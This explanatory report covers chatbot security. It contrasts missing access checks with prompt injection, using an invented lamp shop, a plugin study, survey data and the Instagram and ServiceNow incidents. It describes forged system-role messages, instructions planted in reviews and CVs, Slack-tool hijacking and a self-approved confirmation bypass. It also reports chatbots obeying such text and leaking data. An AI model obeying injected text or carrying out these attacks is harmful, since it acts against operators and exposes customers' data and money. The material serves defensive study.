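# Security of AI customer service and recruiting chatbots: prompt injection and access-control failures

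## What these chatbots do and the two ways their security fails

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language. It can often act on their accounts too, for instance by looking up an order, sending a password-reset link or issuing a refund. A recruiting chatbot collects job applicants' details, ranks the applicants and books interviews. Many of these programs now run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is its operator. The operator often buys the chatbot from a vendor, which usually rents the language model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

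Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched an archive of the public web for 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that put an AI chatbot on a website. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including those of universities, local governments and airports. These figures are rough, because only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers tried by hand had a working chatbot, and the search left out more expensive products such as Zendesk and Intercom.

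The security of such a system fails in two main ways. The software around the model may release data or carry out an action without checking that the person asking is entitled to it. Or the model may follow instructions in text it should only have read, such as a product review. The damage can look the same from outside, since either failure can give a stranger someone else's address or money. But the fixes have little in common, so a company that mistakes one failure for the other will work on the wrong problem.

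### An invented shop

Pellow's is an invented online lamp shop. Its support bot can look up orders, change the contact email on an account, refund up to £50 and email a customer the transcript of a conversation. Each ability is a tool, a function that the model can call. A second bot, for hiring warehouse and shop staff, collects applications, ranks them and books interviews. Pellow's, the operator, rents both bots from one vendor.

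### The path of one request

Ruth logs in to her account at Pellow's. Her lamp arrived cracked, so she opens the chat window, gives her order number, 58213, and asks for a refund.

Her browser sends the message to a server, which may be the website's own or the chatbot vendor's, depending on the product. Kaya and colleagues found that plugins for WordPress, the most common website-building system, pass messages to the model provider from the website's own server, while the commercial plugins in their sample route them through the vendor's. Pellow's chatbot also uses the vendor's server.

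The model stores nothing between requests, so the server has to assemble everything the model needs each time. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer questions about lamps and orders, be polite, and pass refunds above £50 to a member of staff. It then adds descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. Some products keep that conversation history on a server and some leave it with the model provider, but eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined kept all or part of it in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new message.

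The server may also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to what the model reads. For Ruth, it might find the returns policy and the product page for her lamp. Many plugins fill the store by automatically copying the shop's own website. When Kaya and colleagues tried these copying tools on real pages, the tools mostly stripped out the page structure and kept all the visible text. A returns policy and a stranger's review could therefore end up in the same store with nothing to tell them apart.

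Each piece of text reaches the model with a message role, a label (usually system, user, assistant or tool) that marks where the text came from and how much authority it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer (for a shop's chatbot, the operator or its vendor), then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. The application sets the role, and the model cannot check it. A vendor's programmer can therefore give a stranger's review the system role by mistake. Kaya and colleagues found that some plugins give that role to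 everything they retrieve.

The model has no connection to the order database. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes an exchange with five steps. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its arguments. The application's code runs the function, then sends the result back to the model. The model either writes an answer or requests another tool. In Ruth's case, the model requests order 58213, receives a result showing that a £38 lamp arrived two days ago, requests a £38 refund, and then writes the reply that appears in her browser.

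Somebody controls the text at each of these stages, and at most of them some piece of software has a chance to refuse.

| Stage | Who controls the text | What could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the browser | Ruth, who can alter anything her browser sends | The server, by requiring a login and rejecting requests in the wrong form |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Pellow's and the vendor | The server, by never accepting such text from a browser |
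| Conversation history | The vendor if its server keeps the history; the visitor if the browser does | The server, by checking the history against its own copy |
| Retrieved text | Whoever wrote it: the shop for its policy, any customer for a review | The software that fills the store, by leaving out what outsiders wrote |
| Tool call | The model, under the influence of all the text above | The tool's own code, by checking the account, the order and the amount |
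| Tool result | Whoever filled in the record, including customers who leave delivery notes | The tool's code, by returning only the fields the task needs |
| Reply | The model | The server, by inspecting the reply before it sends it on |

The model can also refuse a request, but its refusal depends on the customer's wording and on everything else in the prompt. Code that compares the account number on an order with that of the logged-in customer gives the same answer however the request is worded. The tool call matters because it is the last point at which ordinary code can block a payment. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in anything the application already knows. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, for example, the refund function should take no order number from the model, and the code should supply it. OpenAI offers this as a way to make tool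 calls more reliable, but it also improves security, because no text that the model reads can then redirect the refund to a different order.

### A missing access check

Any request for private data requires two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation decides whether that person may have the data. Ruth's login authenticates her, but the system must still check that order 58213 is hers.

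Suppose nobody wrote that check. Tom, another customer, logs in to his own account and asks the support bot about order 58214, which isn't his. The system prompt tells the model to look up whatever order the customer names, so the model calls the lookup tool, which returns the order along with a neighbour's name and address. Tom gets this data without deceiving anyone. Security engineers call this flaw, in which changing a record number in a request returns someone else's record, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). It is much older than language models, and a web form with the same code behind it would leak the same data.

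The lookup tool in this story is also a confused deputy, a program that a user gets to do something the user has no right to do. The tool can read every order because it has to serve every customer, but Tom is allowed to read only his own. Access checks were missing in the Instagram account takeovers of 2026, which Meta traced to code outside its AI support tool, and in the exposure of McDonald's job applications that Ian Carroll and Sam Curry described in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025).

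### Text that the model should only have read

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes the model act against the operator's instructions. In direct injection, the text comes from the person talking to the chatbot, such as a customer trying to get a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In indirect injection, the text is in material that the chatbot reads, and the person who wrote it may never use the chat. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruiting example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025): a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, and a system meant only to score the CV obeys. The hiring bot at Pellow's could fail in the same way.

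Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies it only to attacks by a third party, not by the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks by either, without distinguishing them. The broader sense is more useful to an operator, because a customer seeking an undeserved refund is as much an outsider to the shop as the author of a planted review.

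Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection (Willison, 2024), though people often confuse the two. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves two, the model provider and a user who tries to get round the provider's safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection involves three: the provider, the operator who built something on the model, and an outsider who works against the operator. An injected request can therefore be innocent in itself. Refunding £30 for a lamp doesn't breach a provider's rules on dangerous content, so a model that is very hard to jailbreak can still refund the wrong person.

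### Why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers know how to prevent. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and part of that text runs as a command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database never interprets that text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

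David C argues that a language model has no place for such a blank. The system prompt, the customer's message, the review and the order record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which it uses only to predict the next token. Role labels are part of that sequence. Training can make a model give them weight, but nothing in the architecture forces it to.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives experimental evidence that how a text sounds can outweigh its role label when a model identifies the text's source. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal states which role the model assigned to a piece of text. They used identical passages under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from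 OpenAI, and looked at the passages in which the model had been reasoning to itself. On average, the classifier put the probability that these passages were the model's own reasoning at 85% with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labeled the whole conversation as the user's.

One conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when they measured the most.

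Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a word one numerical representation when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. Its premise is that further training of a standard model cannot enforce any separation. Experiments measure how well the resulting models keep the two apart, but they don't guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

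David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind SQL injection has, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". An operator can fix the lookup tool that served Tom, but can only reduce the odds that the model goes wrong and the harm when it does. OpenAI is more hopeful about the odds. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human support worker, though it adds that such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Both advise limiting the harm in the meantime. OpenAI compares the model to a worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer assumes that some customers will mislead the worker, and uses ordinary software to cap the amount.

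### Telling the two failures apart

Most incidents fall into one of two groups, depending on whether the attack would still have worked if the model had followed its instructions perfectly. If it would have, the fault lies in the software around the model.

In Tom's case, the model followed its instructions perfectly, and Tom still got his neighbour's address. A better model would also have fetched the order. Pellow's has to fix the lookup code so that it compares the order's owner with the logged-in account and returns nothing when they differ.

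Suppose that Pellow's takes returns for 30 days and that the rule appears only in the system prompt. On day 90 a customer invents a long story about a promise from the shop's manager, and the support bot refunds £45. A model that kept to its instructions would have declined, so this is direct prompt injection. The best fix may still be in software, because the refund tool can look up the delivery date and refuse after day 30, whatever the customer tells the bot. The question identifies the cause of an incident, but that is not always the best place to fix it.

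Some incidents involve both faults. Suppose a planted review leads the support bot to email Ruth's transcript to a stranger. The attack depends on injection, because a model that always followed Pellow's instructions would have ignored the review. It also depends on a transcript tool that sends to any address the model supplies. Restricting the tool to the contact email on Ruth's account would stop this attack, but the bot can also change that email, so Pellow's would need a check on email changes too.

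## How often such flaws are found

Nobody has counted these failures across all the chatbots that companies run. The closest thing to a count is a study of 17 plugins by Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Most other figures come from companies that sell security services. These figures measure other things, such as the share of surveyed firms that recall an incident or the mix of flaws that paid testers reported.

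### Two design mistakes in 17 plugins

The researchers searched the WordPress plugin directory and kept seven of the 116 results. They excluded the others for reasons such as having fewer than 50 installations or no way to load the site's own information. They added ten commercial plugins that work on any website, installed all 17 on a test site and examined the traffic between the browser and the server. To count the sites using these plugins, they searched the web archive for the marker that each plugin leaves in a page's code.

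The eight plugins that kept conversation history in the visitor's browser ran on about 8,000 sites, and none of them checked the history the browser sent back. If Pellow's used one of them, Tom could edit the history to make it look as if the support bot had already promised him a refund. In seven of the eight, he could also add a message with the system role, which the model would treat as coming from Pellow's. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would obey the forged message, because it couldn't distinguish it from a real one. The flaw is therefore in the plugin, and the vendor can fix it by keeping the history on the server, or by having the server sign each message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature doesn't match.

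The 8,000 sites result from only eight programming decisions. Two plugins account for about four fifths of the sites, so a fix by one vendor can lower the total by thousands.

The other mistake was in how plugins labeled retrieved text. Fifteen plugins could copy pages from the operator's website, including strangers' comments. The right label for such text is the tool role, which carries the least authority, but only one plugin used it. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the label by questioning the chatbot, so one or two of the inferred labels may be wrong.

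Site owners were unlikely to notice either problem, because none of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its dashboard and only two of the 15 showed which retrieved text the model had received.

### Measurements on live websites

Kaya and colleagues tested forged conversation histories on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot for its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. A request preceded by a forged message worked on 56% when the message had the system role and 55% when it had the assistant role. Together, the methods extracted prompts from 219 sites, or 73%.

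The researchers could not see the true prompts, so they counted a leak whenever a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. Most of the extracted prompts were probably real rather than invented by the model, because 76% closely matched templates that the vendor or others had published. The match also means that most of the prompts held nothing secret. The 73% figure mainly measures how often a forged message made a chatbot do what it otherwise refused to do. It applies only to 2024, because the vendor has since fixed the flaw.

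For indirect injection, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the same plugin. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, such as why a named customer had disliked a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, so their models were receiving text that any customer could write.

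That is 13% of the 100 shops sampled, and the true share among shops of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21% (a 95% confidence interval). For a shop that displays reviews, as Pellow's does, the more relevant rate is 13 out of 36, or 36%, with an interval of roughly 22% to 52%. Both rates are probably too low, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers at all. The researchers planted nothing, so the rates show how many shops were already vulnerable, but not whether anyone had exploited them.

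The damage that planted text can do depends on what the chatbot can do. In April 2025, about three months after the plugin's vendor launched support for tools, the researchers found 144 chatbots with tools switched on, about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. Forty-three could search the web, 40 could offer calendar bookings, 10 could post messages to the company's Slack workspace, and 42 had functions that the operator had written, such as tracking orders or calling in a human agent. The researchers did not call any of these tools but learned of them from details that the plugin leaked in the code of its chat window.

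### Experiments on role and system prompt

Live sites differ in too many ways to show the effect of any one choice, so Kaya and colleagues built a sales assistant with 35 product pages copied from a real water bottle shop. They tested it with 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. They ran every combination of settings ten times.

In the direct attacks, the attacker tried to make the chatbot do one of three things: reveal its system prompt, write a short computer program, or misuse its tool for posting to the shop's Slack by sending a link of the attacker's choosing to a channel that the whole company reads. The program stood for any unrelated work done at the operator's expense.

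The researchers based their system prompts on ones they found on live sites. The ordinary prompt gave the chatbot its job without strict limits. The hardened prompt forbade tasks outside that job, and a third version also explicitly forbade programming. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the models, for the program and the Slack tool.

| Goal | Role of the attacker's text | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt that also bans programming |
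|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | System | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Write a program | Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Write a program | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | System | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Assistant | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The system rows cover only OpenAI's five models, because the others don't accept further system messages in the middle of a conversation.

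An attacker who could only type into the chat rarely got the chatbot to write a program, and never did against a hardened prompt. The same request often worked when the attacker forged the message's role. The researchers attribute this to providers' training examples, which teach models to refuse users who try to override the system message. A message with a forged role falls outside those examples and gets the authority that training reserved for the operator.

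The hardened prompts did not protect the Slack tool, probably because sending notifications is part of the chatbot's job, whereas programming can be forbidden outright. The attack changed only the channel and content of a notification, so a rule against unrelated tasks didn't prevent it. The tool also had its own instructions, which were the same in all three versions. The researchers conclude that hardening the system prompt and hardening the tool's instructions are largely separate jobs. The stricter prompts sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. When the attacker's text had the assistant role, GPT-4.1 misused the tool in none of ten runs with the ordinary prompt and in all ten with each of the stricter ones.

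The averages also hide large differences between models. With the ordinary prompt and the user role, 37% of attacks on the Slack tool succeeded, but 40 of the 41 successful attacks were against four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models. The other seven models together failed once in 70 runs.

In the indirect attack, the attacker posted a review on a product page, and a customer then asked the chatbot about that product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer the links. When the software put the review in a message with the tool role, the attack worked in 13% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the hardened one. When it added the review to the end of the system prompt, as several plugins did, the rates were about 40% and 35%, respectively.

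That last arrangement was most dangerous with some of the more capable models. With the ordinary prompt, the attack never worked on six of the 11 models. On the other five (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini 2.5 models), it worked in five to ten out of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to these models being better at following any instructions in the system prompt, including those a stranger wrote.

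Ten runs show how consistently a model responds to one piece of text. The researchers mostly used one text per goal, the best of five drafts, and a different text could work better. In a smaller trial, blunter wording sometimes made the indirect attack about four times as effective.

Providers have since replaced all 11 models with newer ones, so the percentages describe 2025, though they may still hold for some live sites. Two of the broken chatbots that the researchers found when checking sites by hand had failed because the provider had retired the model they called, which suggests that some owners don't switch models until they have to.

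### Two defences and the vendors' replies

Kaya and colleagues tried two cheap defences. The first, UGCBuster, finds the user-written sections of a web page so that the copying software can leave them out. It sorts the page's text by its position in the page's structure and asks a language model to look for signs of user comments, such as usernames, timestamps and question-and-answer threads. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections every time and wrongly flagged one other, at about five cents a page. This is a good result on a small sample. Because the chatbot never reads the removed text, the defence doesn't depend on how persuasive that text is. But the model inside UGCBuster does read it, and the researchers didn't test UGCBuster against reviewers who tried to evade detection.

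The second defence had a language model rewrite each tool's instructions to include rules against hijacking, such as using only the channels set in advance. This stopped between 40% and 75% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For the Slack tool, code that takes the channel from the shop's settings would work better. The conference's reviewers said it was unclear how well either defence would work against adaptive attacks, which attackers revise to beat the defence in place.

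In October 2024 the researchers told all eight vendors about the forged histories, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin moved the history to its server and adopted stricter prompt templates by December. The developer of the second most popular plugin did not fix the flaw, saying that some customers' workflows depend on being able to change messages, but it now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six had not fixed the problem by the time the researchers wrote up their results. By the study's counts, the seven unrepaired plugins ran on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. The researchers also warned the two most popular vendors about indirect injection, and neither acted.

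For nearly two years, ordinary security review did not catch the missing check that allowed forged conversation histories. Two of the WordPress plugins each had more than ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, mostly for familiar web weaknesses such as SQL injection.

### Planted instructions on the open web

The chatbots of 13 shops read reviews, but that doesn't mean anyone has planted instructions in those reviews. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched about half of a web archive for October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million websites, or about one site in 87,000.

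Site operators had written 81% of these themselves, typically to confuse or turn away the programs that copy web pages for AI companies, so most were not attacks on the site's own chatbot. Only 220, spread over 81 sites, came from visitors' comments and posts, the route that matters for a shop with reviews. Adding finds from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, of which only 13 tried to extract secrets and 48 promoted a job candidate.

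Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were asked to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which is what the plugins' copying tools usually produce, and in about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. The injections came from the web, and many were crude and aimed at other kinds of program. The test also didn't cover misuse of tools, such as one that issues refunds, because a summariser has none.

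The search gives a lower bound. It missed injections written in other languages or unfamiliar words, and it didn't cover pages behind a login or private documents, such as CVs sent to hiring bots. The low count suggests that a shop whose bot reads reviews probably has no hostile ones today, but an attacker who targets that shop could succeed with a single review.

### Surveys of companies

Several security companies publish surveys, with results ranging from 13% to 84%. IBM sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm (IBM 2025), and published the latest edition in July (IBM 2026). Cobalt, which published *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, sells penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The highest figure, 84%, is from HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, schemes that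 pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 13%; another 8% didn't know |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 21% |
| Cobalt, 2026 | 450 security professionals | A security incident involving a language model in the past year | About 20%; another 18% were unsure and 19% wouldn't answer |
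| HackerOne, March 2026 | More than 300 security leaders at companies with at least $250 million in revenue | At least one AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year | 84% |

The exact figure of 21% for 2026 comes from the law firm Alston & Bird; IBM's own announcement gives "more than 20%".

Every organisation in IBM's sample had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations. The share of all companies must be smaller, though the study can't show by how much. The rise from 13% is probably more informative than either figure, since the method stayed much the same, but more organisations also had AI systems to breach. HackerOne's 84% is so high partly because it includes vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so a company whose own testers found a weak spot in a pilot project would count. Only people who manage or test AI systems could respond,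 so firms without such staff were left out.

The share of Cobalt's respondents who had an incident would be 57% instead of 20% if everyone who was unsure or declined to answer had in fact had one. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) attributes 44% of the reported incidents to shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. That leaves about 11% of respondents with some other kind of incident, and an unknown share of those involved customer service bots.

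IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls. But only 40% of all the organisations in the study had such controls, so most would have lacked them anyway. If both figures describe the same 602 organisations, about half of those without an AI breach also lacked them. The gap between 92% and about half is still large, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because people at the breached organisations judged their own controls after the breach. "Access controls" here also means limits on who can reach a company's models and data. A firm could have these and still run an order lookup that never checks whether the order belongs to the customer.

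IBM's findings on causes help separate software faults from model faults. The most common causes of AI breaches in 2026 were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM lists prompt injection among the most expensive kinds of incident, at an average of $5.89 million against $4.99 million for all breaches, but its summaries don't give the frequency of prompt injection.

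### Penetration tests and bug bounties

Testers' records have an advantage over surveys because a professional has confirmed each flaw. Cobalt found that prompt injection made up 37.6% of the flaws its testers reported in AI systems. Disclosure of sensitive information made up 6.2%, and excessive agency (giving a model more powers than its task needs) made up 4%.

These percentages are shares of the flaws found, not of the systems tested. If testers found eight prompt injections in one chatbot and no flaws in nine others, prompt injection would account for 100% of the flaws but affect 10% of the systems. Cobalt's published summaries omit the number of AI systems tested, so readers can't work out the share of systems affected. The clients are also companies that chose to pay for a test, and tests of AI systems naturally look for flaws peculiar to AI. Testers may well record a lookup tool that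 returns other people's orders as a flaw in an ordinary web interface, in which case the AI figures would understate missing access checks.

Across more than 2,700 organisations, testers rated 32% of AI findings as high risk, against 12% of findings overall. Clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, compared with 77% of those in programming interfaces. Cobalt attributes much of the gap to faults inside the models, which clients can't repair. Similarly, Kaya and colleagues found that one vendor's change helped thousands of sites, while the sites' owners could do little by themselves.

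Bug bounty figures mostly describe growth in reports, which partly reflects more searching. HackerOne (2025) announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen 540% in a year. Over the same year, the number of customer programmes that invited reports on AI rose 270%, to 1,121. Reports per programme therefore rose by about 70% (6.4 times the reports across 3.7 times the programmes). Some of that rise could come from researchers getting better at finding such flaws, since 70% of those surveyed used AI tools in their work.

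Growth may have slowed since then. HackerOne (2026) put the rise in all valid AI reports at 222% over two years, whereas the 2025 announcement gave 210% for a single year. If both figures count the same thing, almost all of the increase came in the earlier year. Reports of leaked system prompts rose by 557% over the two years, but without a starting number, that could mean a few dozen reports or several thousand.

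### Incident databases and the missing rate

A rate is hard to derive from public databases of AI incidents because their entries vary a great deal in what they record. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes a test by the security firm Immersive Labs in which 88% of participants got a chatbot to reveal sensitive information. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation and classed the case as a hazard, with no actual harm reported. The entry also has the label "customer service", so a count of entries under that label would include a vendor's exercise alongside real leaks.

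Users' own accounts are closer to real events. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected complaints about AI agents from Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 163 (2.5%) concerned exposed information. In one, an agent had replied with real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. The 2.5% is a share of the complaints people chose to post about agents of every kind, so it isn't a failure rate for customer service. People may also post less often about leaks than about annoyances, because the person whose information leaks usually doesn't see the conversation.

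None of these sources gives the number of incidents per deployed chatbot. Kaya and colleagues know roughly how many sites run the plugins but did not count incidents, and the surveys include incident counts but not the number of chatbots. None of the sources has much information on recruiting bots.

Least is known about how often access checks are missing. Tool names and descriptions that leaked from the 42 chatbots with custom tools suggested that some of the tools could query databases, look up orders or recover passwords. Kaya and colleagues did not test these tools, because that would have meant invasive probing of live businesses, so it is unknown how many of them check that an order belongs to the person asking.

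## Checking that the person asking may have what they ask for

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, strangers could take over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool because the software behind it failed to compare two email addresses. Instagram's owner, Meta, gave this cause in the letters it had to send to state attorneys general to report the breach.

### The Instagram takeovers

The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, helps people who can't get into their accounts, for example by emailing them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the breach to a bug that kept the system from checking whether the email address a person supplied matched the one on file for the account. The system should have rejected the request if the addresses differed. Instead, it sent the link to the supplied address, and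 whoever opened the link could choose a new password.

The new password was enough to log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a device. The attackers who published a video of the method said that it failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site. The login page required the second factor separately, so an error in the recovery tool did not remove that requirement.

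Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Meta counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It calls the total an upper bound because some of these users may have been resetting their own passwords, as the tool intended.

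On the day it discovered the abuse, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. It promised to repair the address comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

### Where press accounts differ from Meta's

The press gave several start dates for the attacks. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) both cite a 404 Media report that hackers had known of the flaw since March. That month, Meta (2026) announced that its support assistant had begun helping some users in the United States and Canada to log in. Both dates could be right, since hackers may have known of the flaw for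 weeks before 17 April, the date of the first breach that Meta could identify.

The latest count comes from *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article based on internal Meta documents. It reports that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts and that hackers breached 20,000 of them, which matches Meta's filing. The other 14,000 are probably accounts for which an attacker obtained a reset but couldn't log in, for instance because the owner used two-factor authentication. The hackers changed the usernames on more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames sell for high prices, which explains much of the interest in the flaw.

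It is less clear whether the fix worked at first. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts and hackers claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed a claim that Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat, while its servers still accepted the same requests. That claim contradicts Meta's letter, in which the company dated the removal of the faulty code to 31 May.

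Some of the late reports may describe Meta's clean-up, during which it sent reset notices and required new security checks. That would not explain the case of Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher who studies app code and reported the takeover of a secondary account that had two-factor authentication. Neither side supplied evidence to settle the question. If the claim about the button was true, the repair would not have stopped attackers, because a program can send the server the same request without the button.

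As of 10 June 2026, the tool was still off. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and to leave its other AI support running. That experiment is probably the tool that Meta told the attorneys general it had disabled, because Meta wrote to them that the fault was in the Instagram recovery entry point.

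### Whether this was prompt injection

The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) used "prompt injection" in its headline, and many news reports described hackers tricking the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, explained the reasoning behind this view to Krebs on Security. Attackers can talk human support staff into handing over an account, he said, and chatbots are just as ready to help and as easy to persuade.

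Meta told the attorneys general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also doubted that the case counts as prompt injection, but he blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete a takeover in one step.

The test is whether the attack would still have worked if the model had followed its instructions perfectly. According to Meta, it would have, because the model's job was to pass on a request for a reset link, and the software behind it was supposed to reject a request with the wrong address. The conversations reported in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* support this. The hackers gave a username and a new email address, asked the bot to link the two, and did not try to override a rule.

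Some doubt remains because nobody outside Meta has seen the model's instructions. If they told the model to compare the addresses, the model failed too, and both readings are partly right. Meta also had a motive to say its AI was not at fault, since it began offering businesses an AI customer service agent at about the same time. But making a false statement to attorneys general would be a serious risk.

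The fix is the same under either interpretation, because the code that sends the link has to refuse to send it to the wrong address. But a company that treated the case as prompt injection might have bought a filter for manipulative text, and these messages contained almost none.

The tool appeared to run a check by sending a one-time code to the new email address and asking for it back. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the code had arrived in the mailbox shown in the hackers' video. But this check proves only that the person controls the new address, so an attacker who supplies their own address will always pass.

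The other checks were weak too. The tool seems to have treated a familiar location as a sign of ownership, although anyone can appear to be elsewhere by using a VPN, which relays internet traffic through another place. According to MacRumors, the tool prompted some users for a selfie, and attackers got past that check with AI.

### ServiceNow's virtual agent

A flaw made public in January 2026 involved the same misplaced trust in an email address. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal support, including Virtual Agent, a chatbot through which employees order equipment or report faults. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could use the chatbot as that employee. He reported this on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420*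 (2026), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

Organisations can connect Virtual Agent to outside chat services such as Slack. The software then has to check whether the service may connect and which employee is writing. The service connects by presenting a secret that works like a password. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer for a new group of connections meant for AI agents, so anyone who learned it could reach all of those customers. The software identified the employee by email address alone, without requiring a password or second factor, so each customer's own login protections had no effect.

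Costello judged that these two mistakes alone would have done little damage. An attacker could write to support staff under a colleague's name but couldn't see the replies. The danger came from an AI agent that ServiceNow installed for every customer of the product. The agent could create records in any database table, including those for user accounts and their privileges. In a test, Costello had it create an account and make that account an administrator.

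ServiceNow had configured the agent to ask for confirmation before creating a record. But the agent asked in the same conversation, so the attacker could approve the request, even without seeing the question. A confirmation adds protection only if it goes to someone other than the person who made the request.

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the agent. Costello recommends that customers also require a second factor whenever software links an outside chat identity to an account, because a secret can always leak. He warns that changing the relevant setting isn't enough, because the script that makes the link must also do the check.

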